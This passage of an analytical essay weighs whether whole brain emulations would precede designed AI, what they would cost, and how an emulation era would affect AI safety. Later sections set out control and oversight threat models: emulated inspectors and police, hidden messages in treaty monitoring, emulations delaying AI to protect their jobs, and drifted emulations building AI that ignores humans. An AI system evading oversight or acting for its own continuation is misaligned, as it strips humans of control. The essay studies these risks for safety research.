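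### Emulations chosen for obedience

Caplan concludes in a short assessment for Econlib that the difference between emulations and general AI "will be modest". In his review of the book, he asks why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who have little personal life and never complain. He argues in another Econlib post that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners do not have to spend anything on frightening them into compliance.

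Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people remain recognisably human even when their working habits differ greatly. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week on average between 1820 and 1850, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today.

Caplan then checked 23 claims from randomly chosen pages of the book and judged Hanson about 80 per cent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four and counted 12 real disagreements among the other 19. Half of these disagreements came from Caplan's assumption that emulations would be robot-like. Hanson answered that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asked Caplan for evidence that robot-like workers do better in modern jobs.

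According to *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan argues that most people would not consider emulations human, so the law would not protect them, and humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Hanson read about the economics of slavery and found no support for the complete docility Caplan expects. But slave owners could not search a whole population for one suitable temperament and then copy it a million times, and neither man has evidence about that kind of selection.

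The era would last about as long even if Caplan's objection is right. A docile emulation needs as much computing power as a rebellious one, so designed AI would undercut both at about the same time. If docile emulations needed less supervision, they might keep their jobs slightly longer. But if Caplan is right, the end of the era would change much less about how society worked, and humans would be in charge both before and after.

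### Emulations that change a little at a time

The end of the era would be hardest to date if emulations gradually turned into something else. In a passage quoted in *Alexander on Age of Em*, Scott Alexander describes a spectrum from today's humans, through emulations with and without leisure time, to an economy with no people in it. He expects employers to remove emulations' sex drive almost immediately and to give them the equivalent of stimulants to keep them on task. He sees "almost no interesting difference" between a world of such workers and one that runs entirely on other machines.

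Hanson thinks employers would repair and reuse the brain's existing parts, because most of them help people work. Breaks improve productivity even among motivated workers, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love can help people maintain useful relationships. In *Human Legacies*, he still expects many small changes to emulated brains to accumulate, with jobs and social arrangements changing alongside them. As engineers got better at separating parts of the brain, they would also build more of those parts into designed AI.

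*Ems Give Longer Human Legacy* adds that emulations would be better than humans at taking emulated brains apart, so later software would combine both approaches. Hanson thinks that if emulations never arrived, people might properly understand the brain only after developers had invested too much in other methods to use that knowledge.

Even with the same workers and output, the length of the era depends on what counts as an emulation. Suppose engineers replace 5 per cent of the remaining original design of a typical working emulation every month. Half of the original is left after about 13 months, and a tenth after 45. If a worker stops being an emulation when less than half of it comes from the scanned person, the era ends in the second year. If the threshold is a tenth, the era lasts nearly four years. If any descendant of an emulation counts, the era might never end.

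Hanson defines the end of the era as the point when traditional robots become more capable than emulations in nearly all jobs. This definition applies only while people can tell the two apart. He also thinks robots are less certain to displace emulations than to displace humans, because emulations have more ways to improve than humans do.

The argument about tangled code affects how the era of emulations would end, as well as when. If brains are too tangled to learn from, they are probably also too tangled to edit much. Emulations would then stay close to human until a quite different kind of system overtook them, and the changeover would be easier to date. If brains are easy to take apart, neuromorphic AI would arrive sooner, but emulations would be changing too, so the era could end early without a clear end date.

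## Engineering estimates of when emulations would arrive and what they would cost

Hanson's estimates all start when emulations become cheap, with designed AI still far from human ability. But recent engineering studies put the first human emulation at least two decades away, and suggest that running one on today's computers would cost far more per hour than a human expert.

### What researchers have emulated so far

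Neuroscientists have come closest with the fruit fly. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues published a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons that follows the wiring of a real fly's brain. They fitted only one number to experiments, the one that sets the strength of every synapse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, whose report Shiu co-wrote, the model got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. But it does not learn, and its neurons do not fire until they are stimulated.

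The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but nobody has built a working emulation of it. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, blames a lack of data. A 1980s computer chip could already run about 2,000 simple model neurons. But a crawling worm twists too much for microscopes to follow, and the best recordings cover about half the neurons of worms held still.

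At human scale, researchers have mainly tested whether computers can handle the computation. A team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), guessing the connections from an MRI scan of one team member's brain. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. At the slower speed, an emulation would experience about three days in a calendar year, while Hanson's typical emulation would experience a thousand years.

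To make such a model behave like a real brain, researchers also need to know how its neurons respond. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion readings a second. The best optical methods produce about 20 million a second, from a million mouse neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that data collection has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 85 years, but Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits rule out a complete recording of a human brain. Researchers would instead have to infer each neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, using rules learned from small animals, and nobody has shown that this works for a whole brain.

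Neuroscientists also disagree about what a scan must capture. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them. About 70 per cent agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections, but the respondents reached no consensus on which physical features matter.

### Scanning a whole human brain

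The largest piece of human brain scanned in enough detail to see individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain. The images fill 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Software found about 16,000 cells in them, but the original release included only 104 that people had fully checked. Images of a whole brain at similar resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a million times as much.

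Zanichelli and colleagues report that scanning a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, or 300,000 microscope-years. A 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for the AI transition estimates 190,000 microscope-years. Its author used Claude, an AI model, for many of the calculations and for the appendices, so its figures need checking. The memo bases this estimate on a mouse brain scan by 20 microscopes over four years. It describes the scan as if it had already happened, but nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain this way. Schons cites a similar figure from a 2023 Wellcome Trust report, but as a forecast, and with five years of scanning instead of four. Scaling that up to a human brain gives 240,000 microscope-years, so the memo's estimate is still reasonable.

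A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can distinguish its synapses. The memo estimates that it could reduce the job to 16,000 microscope-years and about $4 billion. The estimate assumes engineers can combine the best existing tissue preparation with a much faster microscope, which does not yet have the resolution to trace every connection.

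Schons is less optimistic about cost. Even if software takes over nearly all the checking, he expects the first human wiring diagram to cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, and later ones tens of billions each.

### When the first human emulation might arrive

Schons offers dates and budgets for three stages and calls them optimistic. The later two depend on success with a small brain first.

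| Brain | First convincing emulation | Cost | His allowance for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect or young fish | In 3 to 8 years | About $100 million | Not given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 10 times the cost, 10 more years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

With his allowance for error, the date for a human emulation could slip to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. His budget for the emulation is hard to reconcile with his other figures, because it is less than the $100 billion cost of the wiring diagram the emulation depends on. Either equipment would have to become much cheaper before the project began, or the true cost would have to be towards the upper end of his range.

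Either budget is far more than the field can currently afford. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. *At a glance* puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year, so a $30 billion project would use up 60 years of it. The memo repeats the $0.5 billion estimate but notes that Claude thought $2 billion to $4 billion more likely, in which case the project would still take 8 to 15 years of funding.

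The first human emulation might not suit the economy Hanson describes, in which firms copy particular people who are already excellent at their jobs. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, which would produce a generic human brain without any one person's memories or personality. A generic brain might have to learn a trade from the beginning, and it would fall somewhere between an emulation and neuromorphic AI.

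Advanced AI could speed up the work, but Schons doubts that it would transform the schedule. The project has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many of them involve handling biological tissue, which takes time however clever the planner is. The memo estimates how long the physical steps would take even with help from superintelligent AI:

- Learning how neurons change with experience would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature.
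- Scanning and testing at least one mouse brain would take another 2 to 4 months.
- Scanning and reconstructing the human brain would take a further 2 to 4 months.

These add up to 7 to 20 months if nothing goes badly wrong. The memo gives six months as the extreme case and more than a year as realistic. The first step is the least certain, since nobody knows how many measurements it would take. A million would cost about $100 million, while a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

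### What an emulation would cost to run

Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on how much detail matters. The newer report works through two cases near the lower end of that range. The memo starts from the more detailed case, which divides each neuron into five compartments and updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second. This takes about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, nearly all of it for 170 trillion synapses at 80,000 operations a second each.

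Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so a program can ignore a synapse until a signal reaches it. The memo estimates that this cuts the total computation by a factor of 10 to 50, and that using less precise numbers halves it again. Memory is then the main constraint. The synapses' current states take up 1 to 3.5 petabytes, all of which must stay in fast memory. Nvidia's H100 AI chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, running it costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

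Schons gives a similar figure, 20,000 GPUs with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, but for the simplest kind of model neuron. The memo's figure is for more complicated neurons and depends on savings that nobody has demonstrated on such a large machine. Without those savings, its estimate rises to between 400,000 and a million chips.

The number of synapses is also uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues put the whole brain's total between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion, so the memo's 170 trillion is near the bottom of the range. With 1,000 trillion, an emulation would need about six times as much memory. The memo's estimate includes long-term learning, which both cases in the 2025 report leave out. An emulation built to either of the report's specifications could not form new memories, which would disqualify it from most jobs.

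Zanichelli and colleagues suggest in their report that a cluster like xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, could run a human emulation, and they put its speed at more than 10^20 operations a second. According to the memo, that figure is too high for brain simulations, because the chips reach such speeds only on the dense matrix calculations used in AI. Brain simulations can use only about a fifteenth of that capacity at standard precision.

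### How fast an emulation could think

The memo estimates that an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. In its model, all the chips must finish each step before any of them can begin the next. One step covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, so at five times human speed the machine has 20 microseconds to complete it. With 20,000 chips, calculating the neurons' behaviour takes about 11 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, the machine would have only 10 microseconds per step, which is too short for the calculation alone.

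More chips would shorten the calculation, at a higher price, but communication between them also limits speed. At a hundred times human speed, each step lasts one microsecond, roughly the time a message takes to cross the network and return. At Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times, a step would last a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels 30 metres. If the chips still had to synchronise at every step, the machine would have to fit in a large room and exchange messages almost instantly. Hanson's fastest emulations, at a million times human speed, would likewise need a machine no more than three centimetres across.

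If a firm paid $40,000 for an hour of computing and got one to five hours of human work, each hour of work would cost $8,000 to $40,000. The memo compares this with a senior professional who costs about $200 an hour, which makes the emulation 40 to 200 times as expensive.

Those are today's prices, and they matter most if emulations arrive soon. If the price of computing halves every two years, as in Hanson's cautious growth model, an hour that costs $40,000 now would cost about $39 in twenty years. But memory has improved more slowly than processing. Zanichelli and colleagues found that a leading supercomputer from 2024 had 42,400 times the processing power of one from 2004, but only 540 times the memory. If memory prices fell 540-fold over the next twenty years, the same hour would cost about $74. An emulation that arrived on Schons's schedule might therefore be affordable, but it would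 have to compete with designed AI that had improved for another twenty years.

### Whether designed AI would come first

The memo predicts human-level AI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, so it sees almost no overlap with the dates for emulation. This slightly understates the overlap, because the slow end of that forecast, 2046, is close to Schons's optimistic date of the late 2040s. Other AI forecasts leave more time for emulation to come first. The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave even odds by 2047 or by 2116, depending on the wording of the question, and Hanson's median is roughly 2150.

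The table combines these dates with Hanson's formula for the era's length, using one doubling a month and no adjustments. Its two columns assume that emulations arrive in 2048, near Schons's central guess, or in 2098, at the end of his range.

| Forecast for designed AI | Date | Era if emulations arrive in 2048 | Era if emulations arrive in 2098 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 memo, probable range | 2031–2036 | None | None |
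| 2023 survey, better at every task | 2047 | None | None |
| 2023 survey, all occupations automatable | 2116 | 4.5 months | 5 weeks |
| Hanson's median | 2150 | 7 months | 3.5 months |

Hanson's median includes emulations, so his date for designed AI alone would be somewhat later. Even so, there would be an era of emulations only under forecasts that put designed AI about a century or more away.

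Measured progress since 2023 makes those late dates harder to defend. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026 on the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, which is as much as a twelvefold improvement in the efficiency of AI algorithms would add. Neural recording, one of the main inputs to brain emulation, took about fifteen years to improve twelvefold. The two measures are not strictly comparable, and neither gives a date, but they suggest that the distance left for designed AI is shrinking faster than the distance left for human emulation.

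If designed AI comes first, the physical steps in the memo would lead to an emulation perhaps a year or two later, when the economy would already have cheaper artificial workers. People might still want emulations of particular individuals, but emulations would not do most paid work, so there would be no emulation era.

### An era of slow, expensive emulations

Suppose emulations came first anyway, at the price and speed in the memo. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. All of those chips together could run about 5,000 emulations at five times human speed, enough to do the work of 25,000 people. By Forethought's estimate, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people already do AI software research, so these emulations would add little to it, and the chips running them could not be used to train AI.

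Matching the work of eight billion people would take 1.6 billion such emulations and about 320,000 times the world's stock of chips, which is just over 18 doublings. In Hanson's scenario, the economy doubles every month because emulated labour is cheap, so he could not count on monthly doublings while that labour was still scarce and expensive. At the growth rate in the forecast, from 18 million chips at the end of 2025 to 100 million two years later, the build-up would take about 15 years. If designed AI arrived within 15 years of the first emulation, the era would probably never begin.

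Slow emulations would also experience much less time. At five times human speed, a calendar year contains five subjective years instead of a thousand.

| Doubling time | Length of ten doublings | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed | Subjective time at 5 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | 833 years | 4 years |
| 18 months | 15 years | 15,000 years | 75 years |

Even with the 18-month doubling time from Hanson's cautious growth model, a slow emulation would not have time for the century-long career he describes. A subjective millennium would take it two hundred calendar years. Hanson's claim that emulations could experience centuries or more in a short calendar period therefore fails at this speed, whichever doubling time is right.

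### How emulations could still come first

Governments might halt work on advanced AI for long enough that emulations arrive first. The memo gives a 10 per cent chance that politics would permit a worldwide halt, even if emulations could in principle make AI safer. It assumes that a halt has the same chance of collapsing in each month it lasts. If emulations need 12 months and halts last 12 months on average, a halt has a 37 per cent chance of lasting long enough. This assumes that the halt begins after AI has become advanced enough to speed up work on emulations. If it begins earlier and emulations take until 2048, a halt that lasts ten years on average has about an 11 per cent chance of surviving until then.

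An era that began this way would end for political reasons. If human-level AI already existed but governments had banned it, it would need no further development, and emulations would keep their jobs only as long as the ban held. Governments might enforce the ban by limiting the supply of AI chips, which emulations would need too.

Progress in designed AI might instead stall below human level for several decades while brain research continued. Existing AI would still help with that research. PATHFINDER, a Google Research tool that traces neurons through brain images, cuts human checking about 80-fold. The Wellcome Trust's 2023 report estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost more than $7 billion, mostly for human checking. Schons now thinks it could take about five years and cost $100 million. If other steps improved this much, human emulation could arrive before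 the date he gives. A stall might also free up money. The memo's author thinks spending on the scale of today's AI industry would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but does not expect emulation before human-level AI.

Emulations might become much cheaper than the memo's main estimate. Its lowest figure already depends on engineers being able to delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the brain behaves, which nobody has tested on a detailed brain model. Specialised hardware could also lower the cost. Hala Point, a brain-inspired computer built by Intel, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these machines would have enough neurons for a human brain, but it would take more than 1,300 to provide 170 trillion synapses.

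The largest saving in computation might come from training a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation. The memo cites an estimate that 10^15 operations a second would be enough for the brain's cognitive work, hundreds of times fewer than its least demanding emulation uses. Its author thinks such a network might reproduce a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but is much less confident that it could follow how the person's beliefs and memories change over years. A network trained only on behaviour would also be closer to the language model trained on a diary than to an emulation. If employers replaced expensive emulations with these networks, the emulation era would be over, because designed AI would be doing the work.

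## What the length of the era means for the safety of the later transition

If emulations arrive first, humanity has to get through two major transitions instead of one, first to an emulation economy and later to designed AI. Nick Bostrom considered this problem in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's summary for an online reading group, he thought the first transition would probably be less risky than going straight to designed AI, but found the overall effect unclear once he added the risk of the second. A longer era between the two would give people and emulations more time that they could use to prepare for designed AI, but it would also leave more time for other things to go wrong.

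### Bostrom's case for emulations first

Bostrom gives several reasons why emulations might make it easier to solve the control problem, which is how to make an AI far more capable than its makers act as they intend. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over the minds around it and the second transition would be less explosive. The mental gap between the AI and its overseers would probably be smaller too. If the emulations were cleverer than today's people, they would also bring some of the benefits of improving human brains, a path to superintelligence that Bostrom described in The Conversation as perhaps the most attractive. Finally, the group that led in emulation technology would extend its lead, and might be able to develop AI with little disturbance from rivals.

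The argument about the lead depends on how fast emulations run. If a group had emulations running at 1,000 times human speed and its rivals were a month behind, it would have 83 subjective years to work on AI before they caught up. But that lead would also give the group enormous power over everyone else, and its members might not spend the time on safety.

Running emulations faster closes only part of the mental gap between them and designed AI. A fast emulation could spend subjective weeks checking a plan that an AI produced a few minutes ago, but it might still fail to understand reasoning beyond any human's ability. Designed AI could use the same hardware, so the emulations might not stay faster for long.

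Bostrom had doubts about the first transition as well. People understand roughly how other people behave, but much less about how a modified emulation would. Emulations might inherit human values, but this could require a more accurate copy than an employer needs, and humans often treat one another badly. He also considered whether emulations would make the transition slower, which would leave more time to correct mistakes. However, a slow transition makes it more likely that several competing powers end up sharing the world, which he thinks is dangerous too.

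Grace adds that the first transition might not be slow, because there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. If the modelling of brain cells came last, as in Hanson's narrow transition, completing it would turn a useless model into a capable worker, and existing computers could immediately run many copies of it.

### How much safer the second transition has to be

Let *p₁* be the risk of catastrophe when emulations arrive, and *p₂* the risk when designed AI arrives later, provided the world has survived until then. The total is

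total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose that going straight to designed AI carries a 30 per cent risk and that the arrival of emulations carries a 10 per cent risk. These figures, and the others in this calculation, are illustrative. The direct route then has a 70 per cent chance of ending well. The emulation route has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the second transition, so to match the direct route it needs about a 78 per cent chance (0.7 divided by 0.9) of getting through that transition. The emulation route is therefore safer only if *p₂*, the risk in the second transition, is below about 22 per cent.

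Emulations would therefore have to make designed AI about a quarter less dangerous to justify the risk of creating them. The improvement needed depends heavily on how dangerous the direct route is. If the direct route carries a 60 per cent risk, *p₂* can be as high as 56 per cent, which is only 7 per cent lower. If it carries a 10 per cent risk, creating emulations is already just as risky, so the second transition would have to be perfectly safe. This fits Bostrom's view that promoting emulation makes more sense for people who are pessimistic about humans solving the control problem themselves.

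### Dangers that build up during the era

Both of these figures are what Bostrom calls step risks, dangers incurred once by passing through a change. The era between the two changes adds a state risk, which accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. War between emulation powers is one example. If *S* is the chance of getting through the era safely, the highest acceptable value of *p₂* becomes

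1 − 0.7 / (0.9 × S)

A state risk of 5 per cent over the whole era lowers the threshold from 22 to 18 per cent. A risk of 10 per cent lowers the threshold to 14 per cent, and a risk of 20 per cent lowers it to less than 3 per cent.

How fast the threshold falls depends on whether the danger accumulates with calendar time, economic growth or subjective time. The risk of a volcanic eruption depends on calendar time, however fast emulations think. The danger from new weapons may grow with each doubling of the economy, since new technology arrives at roughly that pace. The risk from feuds, conspiracies and changes of ideology among emulations may depend on how much subjective time they experience. The table assumes that the economy doubles every month and emulations run at 1,000 times human speed. It shows the highest acceptable *p₂* for a state risk of 1 per cent per calendar year, per doubling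 or per subjective decade. "None" means that the emulation route is worse than the direct one even if the second transition is perfectly safe.

| Length of era | 1% per calendar year | 1% per doubling | 1% per subjective decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 22% | 21% | 15% |
| 5 months | 22% | 18% | None |
| 10 months | 22% | 14% | None |
| 20 months | 21% | 5% | None |
| 40 months | 20% | None | None |

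Risks that accumulate with calendar time barely matter in an era this short. If the risk is 1 per cent per doubling, the advantage of the emulation route disappears after 25 doublings. If it is 1 per cent per subjective decade, the advantage disappears after about 250 subjective years, which is only three months of calendar time. Tying risk to subjective time is probably too pessimistic for wars, because emulations could plan a war in subjective time but would still have to build the weapons in calendar time. It is more plausible for political breakdown, which does not depend on manufacturing.

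A short calendar era is therefore not necessarily safe. Emulations would experience more than eight subjective centuries in Hanson's ten months, and few human states have lasted that long without a revolution, civil war or conquest. Most such upheavals do not destroy a civilisation, but emulations would have more destructive technology than most past states.

Bostrom thinks the state risk of the present, before advanced AI, is low compared with the step risk of creating it. In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei says she thinks he may underestimate the state risk. She notes that we see no alien civilisation among some 10^22 stars, which suggests that at least one step towards colonising space is extremely hard. If that step still lies ahead, it is probably a danger that comes before advanced AI rather than a takeover by an AI that spreads through space, because such an AI would be as visible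 as the civilisation it replaced.

On this view, an emulation era that came before the hard step would carry a high state risk. A longer wait for designed AI without emulations would too, so the argument does not clearly favour either route. A reader in the same discussion also objects that an AI could destroy a civilisation without then colonising anything.

### Which safeguards emulations could speed up

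An emulation's speed helps most with safety work that consists of thinking, such as developing a theory of how to control an AI. Fast researchers would still have to wait for factories, experiments and the consent of biological people. The table compares what could happen in two eras in which emulations run at 1,000 times human speed. The longer era is Hanson's basic case, and the shorter era is what his formula gives if designed AI is ten years away when emulations arrive.

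| Safeguard | What sets its pace | 20-day era | Ten-month era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, proofs and checking of code | Subjective time | 55 years | 833 years |
| Negotiation between emulations | Subjective time | 55 years | 833 years |
| Trial training runs of new AI systems | Hardware | Stock grows by 60% | Stock grows about 1,000-fold |
| Secure data centres and monitored chips | Objective time | 20 days | 10 months |
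| Laboratory and field experiments | Objective time | 20 days | 10 months |
| Laws and treaties that humans must approve | Objective time | 20 days | 10 months |

Some safeguards depend on more than one of these clocks. Emulated inspectors could read all of a data centre's records in an afternoon, but someone would first have to install the equipment that keeps those records. Emulated lawyers could spend a subjective year drafting and debating a treaty in under nine hours, but human legislators would need about nine hours to read it.

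In a 20-day era, biological institutions could do little more than approve or reject what emulations proposed. Even ten months is short for a parliament that has to hear from experts, consult voters and pass a law, and the economy would have grown a thousand-fold by the time the law took effect. Tomasik expects that even in a gradual transition, humans would eventually be unable to keep up and would have to hand power to faster uploads, designed AIs they trusted, or both. If he is right, people who want a say in the second transition need to agree on the rules before the era begins, including who may copy emulations, who may train AI and who can stop them.

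The centuries of preparation also depend on the emulations being very fast. If they could run at no more than five times human speed, the limit estimated for today's hardware, emulated overseers would have little more time to prepare than human ones.

Faster thinking also helps the people building designed AI. If emulations speed up safety research and AI development equally, each step towards designed AI gets only as much safety work as before, however long the era lasts in subjective time. The extra thinking time makes the second transition safer only if safety research depends more on thought, and less on hardware, than AI development does. That might be true of mathematical theories of control. It is less likely for methods that researchers can only test by training large systems, because those tests need the same computers as AI development.

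### Why the safest era may be neither short nor long

A longer era gives more time for every safeguard in the table, but it also adds state risk. The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, combines these effects. It assumes that the second transition would carry the full 30 per cent risk if it followed the first immediately, and that preparation halves this risk every five months. The example keeps the 10 per cent risk from the arrival of emulations and a state risk of 1 per cent per monthly doubling.

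| Length of era | Risk during the era | Risk of the second transition | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0% | 30% | 37% |
| 3 months | 3% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 months | 5% | 15% | 27% |
| 10 months | 10% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 20 months | 18% | 2% | 28% |
| 24 months | 21% | 1% | 30% |
| 40 months | 33% | 0.1% | 40% |

The emulation route is safer than going straight to designed AI only if the era lasts between about three months and two years. The total risk is lowest at about eleven months, which is close to Hanson's estimate only by coincidence. If preparation halved the risk every 20 months instead of every five, the total would never fall below about 36 per cent, and the direct route would be safer than an emulation era of any length.

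The assumption that preparation keeps making the second transition safer is also doubtful. Bostrom thinks faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad for safety because developers with more hardware can build AI by brute force, with less understanding of it. Plentiful hardware also lets an AI improve faster and gives small, less careful projects a better chance of building one. Ten doublings would leave the world with about a thousand times as much hardware as when the era began. Emulations would already be using most of it, so less would be idle for a new AI to take over, but a project that outbid them could still rent a lot of it.

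The emulations who handle the second transition might also have changed by then. Over the eight or so successive careers that fit into ten months, employers would keep choosing the most productive copies and altering them where they could. The emulations at the end might care about very different things from the people scanned at the start. They could solve the control problem perfectly and build an AI that served their own values, with little regard for biological humans. This outcome would count as a success in the formula for total risk unless *p₂* included it.

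### Whether emulations could hold designed AI back

Emulations might be able to prolong their era by delaying designed AI. They would have a strong motive, since designed AI would take their jobs, and at wages close to the cost of hardware, most of them could not afford to keep running without work. But each firm would gain by using cheaper AI before its competitors did, so delay would require a way to stop firms and governments from breaking an agreement that benefits emulations as a group.

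Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes one kind of emulation society that might manage this. Shulman's superorganism is a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. He expects competition to produce such groups because copying and deleting workers freely is so profitable. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, copy it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than about an hour. Emulations that resisted deletion would cost more per task and lose work to those that accepted it.

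Some people already hold views that might lead them to accept deletion. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, just as soldiers risk their lives for their country.

The same willingness would make these emulations unusually reliable police. A government could test one saved copy thoroughly in staged situations, then run millions of copies with the same loyalties. A fresh copy would replace each one after a short time, before its values could drift. Shulman imagines as many as one of these officers for each of the other residents, which would be enough to enforce a ban on dangerous weapons or on experiments with emulated brains. They could presumably watch for forbidden AI projects too.

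He also suggests how rival powers could use copies to enforce a treaty. Each side would contribute members to joint inspection teams, which would run inside open-source software that protected them from tampering. Every member could check the team's sensory feeds and report a violation. Messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them, and the inspectors would regularly return to an earlier saved state. A country could then let them look everywhere without fearing that they would leak its secrets. If enough powers joined, they could form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making authority for the world, which could decide when to build designed AI.

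Resetting an inspector to the same saved state every day keeps its loyalties from drifting, but it also keeps the inspector from learning, a drawback Shulman does not discuss. After five weeks of calendar time, the researchers it inspects could be a subjective century ahead of it. Its government could train a copy in the new methods and save that one instead, but would then have to test the new copy's loyalty again. The inspectors would stay trustworthy only if this testing kept pace with AI research.

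Hiding a forbidden project would also become easier as the economy grew. Suppose training a dangerous AI took 10 per cent of the world's hardware when the era began. After the amount of hardware had doubled ten times, it would take about 0.01 per cent, even if nobody had found a more efficient method. Inspectors would have to search a thousand times as much hardware for a project no larger than before. A delay of a few months might therefore be much easier to enforce than one of several years.

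The competition that produces superorganisms also makes restraint difficult. Shulman expects strict rules in one country to have large economic costs, which matter more when economies double in weeks. If a restrained country doubled every month and an equally large rival doubled every two weeks, the rival would be eight times as large after about three months. Restrained governments might abandon their rules to keep up, or the rival might become strong enough to impose its own values on them.

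Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman considers two powers that could each destroy the other with a surprise attack, but would lose 90 per cent of their own inhabitants to the retaliation. Inhabitants who care about their own survival would see an attack as disastrous, because each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism that treated the same loss as ordinary deletion, and expected to replace its members later, would not be deterred. At one doubling a month, the surviving tenth could grow back to the original number in about three and a half months, provided the attacker still had working factories.

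Even a successful singleton might be a bad outcome. The police who could enforce a ban on AI could also enforce what Shulman calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". A singleton could also form too late to preserve human values. Before then, superorganisms would be under pressure to adopt any change to their minds that raised output, even if it increased the risk of insanity or altered what they cared about. Shulman therefore recommends choosing, testing and educating the earliest emulations carefully, so that later superorganisms and any singleton originate from benevolent people.

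Delaying the second transition is worthwhile only while it lowers total risk. If that transition carries a 20 per cent risk and the state risk is 1 per cent for each month the era lasts, each extra month has to cut the transition risk by at least 0.8 percentage points. A singleton that prevented war could reduce the state risk and so justify a longer delay. Without a singleton, emulations that had run out of useful ways to prepare would be safer going ahead with the transition.

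### When promoting emulation would help

Bostrom does not recommend promoting emulation in every case. Besides pessimism about the control problem, he lists three considerations in its favour:

- not being very worried about neuromorphic AI, a second transition or a world of competing powers
- expecting emulations and designed AI to arrive at around the same time
- wanting superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late

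Extra research has much chance of changing which technology comes first only if the two would otherwise arrive close together. Suppose a funding programme would bring emulations forward by five years, and forecasts of the gap between the two arrival dates have a typical error (one standard deviation) of 20 years. If both are forecast to arrive at the same time, the programme has about a 10 per cent chance of changing the order. If emulations are forecast to arrive 40 years after designed AI, the chance is less than 2 per cent. If emulations would come decades earlier anyway, the programme mainly lengthens the era.

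But a close race means a short era. If the programme brought in emulations five years before designed AI, Hanson's formula would give an era of about ten days, or less than 30 subjective years at 1,000 times human speed. Emulations might still have time for some theoretical work, but not to build much new hardware, and biological people would not have time to make a considered decision. The case for promoting emulations in a close race is therefore strongest if safety needs thinking most, or if emulations could delay designed AI.

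The programme could also fail in a harmful way by leading to neuromorphic AI before emulations. According to Eth, Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI the least safe of the three routes. Eth explains that it would be messier than AI built from the ground up and so harder to align. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* argues that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems of emulation would be quite bad, and that most research programmes that made progress would stop in that range. A commenter on the essay mostly agrees but thinks some mapping of the brain's wiring could make AI safer.

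A spillover like this lowers the break-even point. Suppose a programme has an even chance of producing emulations or neuromorphic AI, and neuromorphic AI carries a 40 per cent risk. For the programme's average risk to match the 30 per cent risk of the direct route, the total risk of the emulation route can be only 20 per cent. If the arrival of emulations carries a 10 per cent risk, *p₂* must stay below 11 per cent instead of 22, before counting any state risk.

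### Whether emulations would be trustworthy overseers

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo behind many of the cost estimates for emulation, concludes that the safety case for emulation is weak, partly because emulations would probably arrive after human-level AI and cost far more than AI or human workers. The memo also expresses doubt that emulations would be especially trustworthy even if they were available in time.

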